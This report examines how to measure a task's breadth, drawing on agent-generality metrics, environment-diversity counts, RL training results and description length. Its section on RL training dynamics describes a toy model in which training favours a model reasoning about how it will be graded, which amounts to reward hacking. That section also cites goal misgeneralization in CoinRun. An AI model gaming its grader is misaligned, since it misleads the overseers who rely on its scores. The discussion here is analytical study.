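# How to measure the breadth of a task

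## What it means to call a task broad

A task's breadth is how much general competence it requires. A machine that only reads postcodes can sort letters well, so sorting letters is a narrow task. Running a school seems to require most of a capable adult's abilities, so it looks like a broad one. The distinction matters in AI governance because some laws and proposals exempt "narrow" systems from rules meant for general ones, and informed people often disagree about whether a given task is narrow or broad.

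In this report, a *task* is a set of situations to handle, with a standard of success and limits on time and resources. A single case, such as one recording to transcribe, is an *instance* of the task. A *solver* is any agent, program or person that meets the standard.

### The breadth of the task and the breadth of the agent

Chess is the usual example of how easily people confuse a task with whoever performs it. Chollet (2019) recalls in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that in the 1970s many people thought chess required the whole range of rational thought. Engineers then built programs that play superb chess and do nothing else. According to Chollet, humans do use general abilities to play chess, but the game doesn't require them, because it can also be played using shortcuts that are nothing like human thinking. So although general abilities are enough for chess, success at it doesn't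 prove that a player has them.

*Agent breadth*, or generality, is how wide a range of tasks an agent can perform, and it is separate from the breadth of any one task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had very little agent breadth, while Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat in 1997, has a great deal. Deep Blue is good evidence that chess is a narrow task, because it played chess that well and could do little else. Kasparov's wide talents are not evidence that chess is broad, since a generally able person can do narrow tasks too.

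Even an agent's breadth depends on what we count as the agent. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, as three almost identical systems, each trained for a single game, because a network trained for Go cannot play chess. The training method therefore covers three games, but each finished network covers only one.

### Two measures of an agent's generality

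The best-known formal measure of agent breadth comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and took their common core to be the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. An environment, for them, is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. A board game fits this mould, and so does a coin-guessing game. Their formula is

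$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards across all these environments, giving each a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count the most.

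Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is high, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations and picks the best entry nine times out of ten. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it.

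Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats it as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Researchers also disagree about how much the choice of reference machine matters. This is the idealised computer on which one measures program length. Legg and Hutter consider the choice nearly harmless, since switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, but *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls it "highly nontrivial". The two views can be reconciled, because a constant of ten bits is small as a program length but can change an environment's weight, $2^{-K}$, about a thousandfold.

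$\Upsilon$ also combines how strong an agent is with how evenly its strength covers different problems, and one may want to measure these separately. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a set of working notes, gives an example in which two agents each average 0.8 over five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on all of them, and the other scores 1.00 on four and zero on the fifth. The first agent looks more general, but evenness alone is a poor guide to generality because tasks differ in difficulty, and failing at the hard ones is not a sign of narrowness.

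The published metric, from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore lines problems up by difficulty first. Write $\psi(h)$ for the agent's average performance on problems of difficulty $h$. Then

$$\text{capability } \Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \text{spread } S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \text{generality } \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

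Capability is the area under the agent's performance curve. Spread is zero when the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, and it grows as the agent's successes scatter across difficulties.

Two agents can have the same capability but different generality. Suppose a steady agent solves every problem up to difficulty 10 and none above. Its capability is 10, the integral of $h\,\psi(h)$ is 50, and the spread is $\sqrt{100-100}=0$, so its generality is infinite. A patchy agent solves half the problems at every difficulty up to 20 and none above. Its capability is also 10, but the integral is 100 and the spread is $\sqrt{200-100}=10$, so its generality is 0.1. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared two real agents, a human and a simple program, on a test of continuing letter series. The program had higher capability but lower generality, because it solved some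 hard series of the kind it was built for and missed easy ones that followed other patterns.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI evaluation should drop "intelligence" and measure generality, which they first define as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They then adopt the idea of spread, but change the formula to measure the scatter of successes around their mean difficulty. For the steady agent above, this gives about 9.1 where the 2021 formula gives zero, and the value rises to about 25.8 if the agent's reach doubles to difficulty 20. The altered formula therefore makes a flawless agent less general as it becomes more capable, which is surely not what anyone wants.

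Each of these measures scores an agent, and none scores a single task. Tasks enter only together, as terms of a sum or points along an axis. $\Upsilon$ gives each environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which depends on the length of the environment's description, regardless of what an agent must do to succeed there. Legg and Hutter describe a very intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does. Its description is long, but an agent can succeed in it by doing nothing. The 2021 metric gives each problem a single number for its difficulty, and a hard piece of arithmetic could have the same number as a delicate negotiation.

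### Three readings of task breadth

When people call a task broad, they may mean that it includes a wide variety of situations. A night receptionist at a hotel, for example, deals with lost keys, double bookings, drunken guests and the occasional fire alarm. Breadth in this sense depends on how many situations differ in what they require, not on the number of instances. A program that multiplies two fifty-digit numbers has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the universe, but one short procedure handles them all.

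Others mean the variety of abilities that the task requires. A surgeon who repeats one operation meets a fairly small range of situations but needs good eyesight, steady hands, knowledge of anatomy, judgement about when to stop, and the ability to communicate with the team. A *demand profile* lists such abilities and the level required of each. But a list drawn up by watching people perform the task may record how people do it, and a machine may need far less, as chess showed.

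The remaining reading starts from that trouble and defines a task's breadth as the generality of the least general solver that would do:

$$B(T) = \min\,\{\,G(s) : s \text{ solves } T\,\}$$

where $T$ is the task, $s$ ranges over its possible solvers and $G$ is some measure of agent breadth. Chess scores low because Deep Blue is among its solvers. At the far end would stand any task that is *AI-complete*, which is to say that its solution would supposedly bring with it a solution to every task that needs human-level intelligence.

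The earlier measures of agents are candidates for $G$, and the choice affects which tasks look broad. If $G$ mixes strength with range, as $\Upsilon$ does, a task may look broad merely because it is hard and weak agents fail at it. The 2021 metric fits the definition better, since a very strong specialist can get a low score. But it gives the top score for generality to a weak agent that solves every easy problem and no harder one, and Hernández-Orallo notes that switching the difficulty axis to a logarithmic scale changes the area under the curve. For many tasks, a rough ranking of known solvers from specialist to generalist will probably be more trustworthy than either formula.

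The three readings often agree. The receptionist's job is broad on all three, as far as anyone can tell, and multiplication is narrow. They disagree about chess, which looks broad if we list what human players use but narrow if we look for the least general solver.

### Breadth, difficulty and duration

*Difficulty* is how much ability or effort a task demands, whether of one kind or many. One formal definition, from *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), is the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find the best policy for the task, including failed attempts and checking. This definition doesn't count the kinds of competence involved. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous number of steps, all of them the same sort of calculation. Most adults can look after a neighbour's children for an evening, yet doing so may involve cooking, settling a quarrel,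 treating a grazed knee, reading a bedtime story and dealing with a power cut.

Duration is also a misleading measure of breadth. Counting the vehicles that pass a junction can take a year, but the work is the same every day. A three-minute emergency call may require the dispatcher to guide a frightened child through first aid, or work out an address from a caller who speaks little of the language. Longer tasks do tend to be broader in practice, because they leave time for more kinds of surprise. But the added breadth comes from the surprises, which a controlled setting can remove without shortening the task.

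Difficulty also depends on who is attempting the task, which breadth should not do if it is a property of the task. Research on human work makes a similar distinction. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision aids in industry, takes from earlier work a contrast between objective complexity, which comes from countable elements of the task, and subjective complexity, which varies with the person. Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues (2021), in *About the Intricacy of Tasks*, draw the same distinction for machines. Their "intricacy" depends only on physical properties of the task and its environment, while difficulty also depends on what a particular learner knows. Breadth belongs on the objective side, provided the task's statement specifies what a solver may know at the start.

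### Writing the task down

All of this assumes that the task is known. A word like "driving" or "research" is not enough to identify it, so any measurement has to start with writing the task down.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) argue that AI researchers pick their tasks case by case and have no principled way to say how two tasks relate. Other branches of engineering take this kind of understanding for granted. An aeronautical engineer can change the wind speed or the angle of descent in a simulation, knows what the change means, and can see how the aircraft responds. Thórisson and colleagues propose a theory that would let people compare tasks, split them into parts, build variants, and estimate the time and energy each one needs.

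The basic unit is the *task-environment*, a task paired with the surroundings in which an agent must accomplish it. The environment consists of variables, their possible values, a starting state, and rules for moving from one state to the next. The task adds goal states, failure states, and a way for the agent to learn what is wanted, which could be a full description, a few hints, or only rewards along the way. The agent's body, including its sensors and moving parts, is part of the task-environment, but its mind is not.

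In a toy example from the same paper, an agent drives over a frictionless surface towards a target. It has ten joules of energy and a pedal that sets the power. At full power it uses all its energy in one second, then coasts and arrives 2.863 seconds after the start. At 0.15 joules per second it takes 9.865 seconds and has 8.52 joules left. A three-second time limit would rule out the slower agent as a solver, and a requirement to arrive with eight joules left would rule out the faster one. The least-general-solver reading depends entirely on which agents count as solvers, so limits on resources can change a task's breadth as well as its difficulty. They also rule out a gigantic table that lists a correct response to every possible situation, which would solve the task without any competence.

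Thórisson and colleagues say plainly that the full theory does not yet exist. Talevi (2023), whose master's thesis reviews the later work, still finds no comprehensive framework. Some of what does exist measures something other than breadth. One proposed yardstick is the share of all possible action sequences that succeed, which is the chance that a random performer would get the task right. A six-digit combination lock scores one in a million by that yardstick, and opening it is about as narrow as tasks get. What the theory already offers is a good idea of what to write down. Adapted to the question of breadth, it comes to five items:

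1. The situations. Which cases can come up, how often, and which ones are excluded?
2. The standard of success. What result counts, how much error is tolerable, and which failures are unacceptable however good the rest is?
3. Time and tools. How long does the solver have, with what energy, money, equipment and help?
4. Prior knowledge. What may the solver have learned or received before it starts?
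5. The boundary. Which neighbouring jobs belong to the task, and which does the environment take care of?

Talevi reports that, in the later theory, a task does not include anything the performer already knows how to do. If a robot comes with a reliable routine for opening doors, then "open the door" is one of its basic moves, and a task in the same building is smaller for that robot than for one without the routine. The thesis also treats the level of detail as part of the task, so a job described in finer detail is a different job.

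People argue most about where to draw a task's boundary. In the comments on a forum post, *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, participants discuss an AI that does everything needed to improve AI systems. One objects that the AI also needs electricity and hardware, and that if humans supply these, it leaves necessary parts of the task undone. Another replies that we can assume such a system has electricity, as we assume a cat has air, but concedes that the line is somewhat arbitrary. The line is arbitrary, but moving it can greatly change the task. If AI research includes obtaining power and hardware, it also includes negotiating contracts and earning money.

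### Four reference tasks

Four tasks serve as examples throughout this report. They differ in almost every respect relevant to breadth, and each needs a precise definition before anyone can measure its breadth.

| Task | Situations | Success | Time, tools and prior knowledge | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribing recorded speech | Recordings within a stated range of languages, accents and sound quality | No more than a stated share of words wrong | A few times the length of the recording; dictionaries allowed, earlier transcripts not | Ends with the written words; no summary or translation |
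| Driving from New York to San Francisco | One trip of roughly 4,700 kilometres on public roads, in whatever weather and traffic occur | Arrival with nobody hurt and no traffic law broken | One week; a sound car, maps and money for fuel | Includes refuelling; a garage does repairs |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers | One mathematical statement | A proof that a proof-checking program accepts | Ten years; ordinary computers and published mathematics, minus any proof of the hypothesis | Ends with the accepted proof; explaining it is separate |
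| Doing alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend | Open problems, many of which nobody has yet formulated | Outside specialists confirm that the results make AI systems more reliable in this sense | Several years; computers, existing AI models and the published literature | Ends with tested methods; persuading companies to use them is separate |

Other people would fill in some of these cells differently, and small changes can alter a task's breadth. If the driver must also do the repairs, the second task requires a mechanic's skills as well. If the published mathematics may include a finished proof of the hypothesis, the third task requires only copying it. The least well-defined cell is the standard of success for alignment research, since specialists may disagree about whether a result holds up, and a solver that satisfies one panel may fail another.

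Transcription looks like the simplest of the four tasks, and it best shows how much depends on the way a task is stated. It is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, so a tolerance of 10 per cent allows 900 errors, 1 per cent allows 90, and 0.1 per cent allows nine.

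An allowance of errors also lets a solver ignore whole kinds of situation. A solver allowed 900 errors can fail on every surname, every technical term and every moment when two people talk at once, and still pass if these are rare enough. It only needs to match sounds to common words. If it is allowed 90, it has to tell "principal" from "principle" and "their" from "there", which takes some grammar and some sense of the topic. If it is allowed nine, a handful of unfamiliar names can make it fail, so it needs to know about the people and things under discussion or be able to find out. Hernández-Orallo remarks in a footnote that changing the threshold of acceptable performance is like having another task, and in this example the new task requires different competences.

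Worse recordings have a similar effect with the tolerance held fixed. Thórisson and colleagues list noise and sensor resolution among the ways to vary a task, and a recording from a phone lying on the table at a hospital case conference is likely to be both noisy and low in resolution. Suppose a cough covers the end of a word, and the dose could be fifteen milligrams or fifty. Telling which may then require knowing the usual dose of that drug, or remembering that someone gave the patient's weight ten minutes earlier. As the audio gets worse, the task depends less on hearing and more on understanding the subject, which could be anything across a varied set of recordings.

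That growth has a limit. If noise hides a stranger's surname and nothing else in the recording points to it, even the most competent transcriber can't recover it, and a tolerance that requires it makes the task impossible without making it broader. Below that limit, breadth depends heavily on which errors count. A wrong dose and a missing "well" add equally to the word error rate. If a hospital accepts ninety errors an hour but no wrong doses, the task probably requires some knowledge of medicine.

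## Counting the different situations a task contains

A task's breadth can be measured by its *environment diversity*, the number of truly different situations it contains. One can count every situation separately, discount those that resemble each other, or train a learner on more and more situations and note when it starts to handle new ones.

The word "environment" comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and means the world where the agent practises. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates this world from the goal set in it. One maze can be used for several goals, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. The goal of grasping a cup can also stay the same while the friction or visual textures change. A task, as defined earlier, includes both the situations and the standard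 of success, so a change in either can make it more varied.

### The raw count

A raw count is easy to make but hard to interpret, because it depends on what is counted. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes a large collection of simulated business jobs for training AI agents. One subset contains 3,200 tasks, which take place in 2,313 environments and involve 1,438 industries, 638 tools and 93 combinations of services. Any of these numbers could be used to measure the subset's variety. The subset keeps 53.5 per cent of the full collection's environments with only 7.4 per cent of its tasks.

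When situations vary continuously, there is no natural unit for counting them. A driver can enter a bend at 50 kilometres an hour, 51, or anything between, and measuring speed more finely would increase the count without making the driving more varied. So a large count by itself is little evidence of breadth. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number of environments in current agent training at about a million, but these might require a million different responses or a few hundred.

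### Discounting near-duplicates

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a count that gives less credit to similar items. It starts from a similarity function, which gives each pair of items a number from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For $n$ items, these numbers fill a square table $K$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The next step is to divide the table by $n$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. These add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of variation. (The similarity function has to be one that produces no negative eigenvalues.) The score is the exponential of their entropy:

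$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

where $0 \ln 0$ counts as 0. If the items have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$. If they are all identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1.

Suppose a night receptionist deals with four guests. Two have lost their keys and two have double bookings. Treat the cases within each pair as identical, and the two pairs as having nothing in common. Then

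$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, the entropy is $\ln 2$, and the score is 2, so the four guests count as two situations. If the cases within each pair have a similarity of only 0.5, the eigenvalues become ⅜, ⅜, ⅛ and ⅛ and the score rises to about 3.5.

Researchers already use the score to check whether automatically generated training material has become repetitive. In *SPADE* (2026), an AI system designs environments in which another agent trains. The score stayed flat over a run of about 400 steps, at 20.8 near the start and 21.0 near the end. Because the score cannot exceed the number of items, *SPADE* compares runs using samples of exactly 24 environments. Variety depended heavily on a corpus of source material. A diversity index was 0.70 in one run with the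 corpus but fell to 0.04 in runs without it.

The count depends on the similarity function, though. Two recordings of the same sentence, one by a speaker from Glasgow and one by a speaker from Texas, have identical transcripts but very different sound waves. To measure the breadth of transcription, it is better to compare the sound waves, since the solver has to cope with differences in sound. In general, the function should compare what a solver has to handle in each situation, but there is no standard function for this. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, find that methods for checking whether a training environment works correctly are well established, while methods for measuring diversity remain under-researched.

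### How many situations a learner needs

One way to avoid choosing a similarity function is to let a learner decide. Train it on a few situations, test it on unseen ones of the same kind, and keep adding training situations until it does as well on the unseen ones as on the familiar ones. If many of the situations are alike in the ways that matter, a small number should be enough. (How a solver copes with situations of a different kind from its training is a separate question, about novelty.)

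Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) ran an influential experiment of this sort in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of the level. A program generates each level from a random number, so new levels practically never run out. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth got new levels throughout training, about two million in total. All nine were then tested on levels none of them had seen, and the ninth did best. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and some gap remained even at 16,000.

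*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the design to a set of sixteen games called Procgen, which includes mazes and a space shooter as well as CoinRun. The training sets ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels, and in some games agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before the gap closed.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a similar threshold in a setting simple enough to analyse, in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on small prediction problems, each with its own hidden list of eight weights. The network saw some inputs with noisy outputs computed from those weights, and had to predict the next output. The researchers varied the number of lists used in training, up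 to about a million. With few lists, the network behaved as though the hidden list had to be one it had trained on, and it did badly on new ones. At around $2^{14}$ (16,000) lists, it began to behave like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any list of weights.

One short formula handles every case in this regression task, and a student who knows the formula needs no training examples. The 16,000 therefore measures how much variety this network needed before it found the formula, not how many different situations the task contains. The CoinRun numbers also depended on the learner, since a larger network and standard remedies against memorising both improved results on new levels. Such learners differ in their *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. A training count therefore depends on both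 the task and the learner. It can still help to compare tasks if the learner stays the same, as it did across the Procgen games, but even then a high count may only mean that a simple rule was hard for that learner to find.

### Training environments for language-model agents

Much of the recent evidence comes from training language models to act as agents, for instance by browsing the web or calling other software. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work. In two of the projects it covers, training across a mixture of web, programming, tool-use and simulated physical environments improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. The survey also describes diminishing returns from adding more environments of different kinds. In another project, no single learning method suited every environment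 as the variety grew, although the best result across methods kept improving. This is some evidence that the added environments differed in what they required.

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) examines why adding environments can fail to help. The researchers collected 200 environments for agents that work from images as well as text, then increased the number of environment types in training while keeping total computing power fixed. Performance did not rise steadily, and at some sizes it fell. They argue that earlier work measured diversity by surface features, such as an environment's description or code, which may not reflect what an agent has to learn in it.

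Their alternative compares environments by the behaviour they call for. They recorded 40 attempts at each environment, half by a small model and half by a stronger one, and had GPT-5 break the attempts into steps such as "identifying the target position". Merging equivalent steps and dropping rare ones left 72 core abilities. They then picked environments one at a time, favouring those that added new abilities and penalising those that overlapped with earlier picks or pulled the model's training in a conflicting direction. Thirty of the 200 environments covered all 72 abilities, and training on a subset chosen this way could beat training on all 200. The other 170 added no core abilities by this measure, though they may well have combined the same abilities in new ways. The list is also based on how these two models worked, so it may include abilities that another solver wouldn't need.

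*AgentMercury* similarly concludes that most of the variation among its business tasks is in the tools available to the agent, and little is in the wording of the tasks. When it mapped the tasks by tool, they fell into clear groups by domain.

Work on the mathematics of training suggests why the right sort of variety should matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., December 2026) sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for the pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

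Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. If a model gets 10,000 practice attempts in one environment, it can use all of them to improve a trick that works only there. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, the model has only ten in which to improve each local trick, but it can still use all 10,000 to improve a strategy that works everywhere.

A blog post, *Physics of RL*, analyzes a related toy model. In each attempt, the model being trained either thinks about how the attempt will be graded or relies on a skill specific to that environment. Either approach can eventually reach perfect performance, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. If thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, it becomes the dominant approach beyond some number of environments. That number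 is higher when this kind of thinking is rarer at the start. The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that neither approach helps the model improve at the other.

This work offers only limited support for measuring breadth. It gives a reason to expect that varied training will produce a general strategy, but it doesn't show that the task requires one, because a thousand separate tricks might also solve it. A strategy that works across many environments also needn't amount to general competence. Guessing what the grader will reward, for example, is a single habit that is useful in many of them. One commenter on the post remarks that arithmetic probably generalises across environments just as well. Varied training favours any strategy that carries over between environments, so finding out which one was learned requires examining the solver.

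### Variation that makes no difference

Irrelevant variation inflates these counts. For example, repainting every CoinRun level in ten colours would multiply the number of levels by ten without changing any of the jumps.

It makes sense to count two situations as different only if they call for different handling. The Vendi score allows for this. If we give levels that differ only in colour a similarity of 1, a repainted game scores no higher than the original. Zhu and colleagues do something close to this when they compare environments by abilities instead of descriptions.

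I think this reply works, but it requires somebody to know which differences matter before the counting starts. Colour, for example, is irrelevant in a platform game but decisive at a traffic light. Changes of presentation can matter too. Zhu and colleagues made two versions of the same set of environments, one in pictures and one in text, with the same underlying logic. For each version, they compared models trained on single environments with one model trained on the mixture. Mixing the environments lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 in the text version and from 48.4 to 43.2 in the picture version. The two versions are different tasks even though the rules are the same, because only the picture version requires the solver to read the state of the game from an image.

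Irrelevant variation also matters in training. A new learner has to learn that colour is irrelevant, and levels in many colours help it do so. Colour can therefore affect how many levels a learner needs, even though it doesn't add to the number of situations a trained solver has to tell apart.

A large count can also miss variation that matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The training levels differed in layout, but none distinguished getting the coin from going to the end.

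### One rich world and one simple goal

The other serious objection is that a task may have one world and one goal and still demand a great deal. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) give the best-known argument for this in *Reward is enough*, where they propose that maximising a simple reward in a rich enough environment could be enough to produce most of the abilities people associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do that well it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember where they are, and perhaps bluff so that other squirrels don't find them. Another is a kitchen robot that has to maximise cleanliness. It might need language to predict future mess from what people say, and social skill to persuade children to make less of it.

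If that is right, a tally that records "one environment, one goal" would rate the squirrel's task as no broader than a thermostat's. The tally should instead count the situations in the squirrel's world, such as winters, thieves, rotten nuts and forgotten hiding places. Huang and colleagues report a related suggestion from research on training agents, that an easy goal in a complicated world may train an agent better than a hard goal in a simple one.

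The argument also depends on the word "maximise". If a task's standard of success is modest, a solver can ignore most of a rich world. If a robot only has to keep the plates clean, a dishwasher would do. The robot needs to bargain with children only if it has done everything easier and still falls short of the standard. A rich world is also not enough if nothing in it affects success, as in Legg and Hutter's example of an intricate environment that gives full reward for any behaviour. So the situations to count are the ones that can make a solver fail.

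This is an important point in favor of Silver and colleagues. To know which situations in a rich world can make a solver fail, we already need some idea of what the solver must be able to do, and we can't get that from counting alone.

### Counting situations in the four reference tasks

For transcription, the raw count is the number of possible recordings, which is enormous and almost useless as a measure of breadth. The effective count for the same recordings rises as fewer errors are allowed, because the subject of the talk then matters as well as the sound. Talks on football and pharmacology are nearly the same situation when the permitted error rate is 10 per cent, but different situations when it is 0.1 per cent.

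A drive from New York to San Francisco contains many situations. Suppose we divide it into 4,700 one-kilometre stretches, of which 4,600 are identical stretches of quiet motorway and the other 100 each present a different situation, such as a whiteout in the mountains, a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, or a mattress in the fast lane. There are 101 kinds of situation, but the Vendi score is only about 1.2, because it weights each kind by how common it is and nearly all the stretches are motorway. That score would be a reasonable summary for a driver who may fail on two per cent of the road. But rare situations should count in full when the standard tolerates no failures. This task requires arriving with nobody hurt, so each of the 100 unusual kilometres matters and 101 is the better number.

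Proving the Riemann hypothesis involves one mathematical statement, so its raw count and Vendi score are both 1. The training count has no clear meaning, because the task has no unseen instances to test on. Counting the smaller problems that come up along the way would describe the prover rather than the task, since two provers who take different routes may share hardly any of them. On environment diversity alone, this is the narrowest of the four tasks, narrower than sorting letters.

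Many problems in alignment research have not been formulated yet, so we can't count them, fill in a table of their similarities, or draw a fair sample of unseen cases to test a learner. We can instead take the problems that researchers have already stated and group those that can be solved by the same methods. The number of groups is a lower bound on the number of kinds of situation in the task, and it rises each time someone states a problem that the existing methods don't fit.

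## Measuring the length of a task's description and of its solution

The Riemann hypothesis is the narrowest of the four reference tasks when we count situations, because it contains only one situation. We could instead measure breadth by *description length*, which is the size of the shortest program or text that specifies a thing. For a task, this can mean three different lengths.

A task's specification, its solution, and the part of the solution that a solver still lacks can have very different lengths. The rules of chess specify the task and fit on a few pages. A program that plays well is a solution, and it is much longer than the rules. A computer that already has such a program installed needs only the command that starts it. People often confuse these lengths. They may call a task simple because it takes one sentence to state, which reflects only the length of the specification,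 or because an AI model needed only a short prompt, which reflects only how much the model lacked.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's version

The usual measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, which also sets the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. For a string $x$ and a reference machine $U$, it is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that prints $x$:

$$K(x) = \min\,\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

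A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input, so it is close to zero if $y$ contains $x$.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* carries this over to tasks by replacing "prints the string" with "does the task well enough":

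$$K^{[\epsilon]}(\mu) = \min\,\{\,L(\pi) : R(\pi,\mu) \ge 1-\epsilon\,\}$$

Here $\mu$ is the task, $\pi$ is a policy (a program that decides what to do), $L(\pi)$ is its length in bits, $R(\pi,\mu)$ is its expected result on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Running time doesn't count, so a one-page program that needs a billion years is a short solution. A second version, based on the work of the computer scientist Leonid Levin, charges for time as well:

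$$Kt^{[\epsilon]}(\mu) = \min\,\{\,L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu) : R(\pi,\mu) \ge 1-\epsilon\,\}$$

where $S(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected number of computing steps. The logarithm comes from the cost of searching. There are roughly $2^L$ programs of length $L$, so anyone who tries them in order and runs each for $S$ steps will use about $2^L \cdot S$ steps before finding the right one. The logarithm of that product is $L + \log_2 S$. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Hernández-Orallo takes this quantity as a basis for measuring a task's difficulty, and a later book chapter, Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *From Tasks to Tests*, builds on the same view of difficulty as a search problem.

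The simplest acceptable policy can be surprisingly crude. Researchers have tested dolphins, pigeons and many other animals on comparing quantities. In one version, the animal sees two panels of dots and gets a reward for choosing the panel with fewer. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* describes a policy that does this without counting the dots. It picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. It is right 86.75 per cent of the time with 100 points per panel, 84.95 per cent with 50, and 74.6 per cent with ten. Many animal studies treat 80 per cent as success, so the policy would pass with 50 points per panel.

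### The length of the Riemann hypothesis and of its proof

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line: every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. The line is short because the reader is expected to know what the zeta function is. The formal statement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, is short because the definitions it uses are in Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory of these functions and a statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. Without the library, a complete specification would also have to include those definitions.

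On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that only two of these files state the theorems and derive them from results in the other 175,185.

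Anthropic staff later used Claude to produce a shorter, readable edition of the proof, and they also wrote a compact edition. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) tracked the line counts of the original and the readable edition. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese news report, separates the new editions' code from their comments and blank lines.

| Version | Date in November 2026 | Lines |
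| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20 | 17,507,967 |
| Original after volunteers trimmed it | 26 | 13,737,791 |
| Readable edition | 25 | 477,927, of which about 300,000 are code |
| Compact edition | 25 | About 113,000, of which about 76,000 are code |

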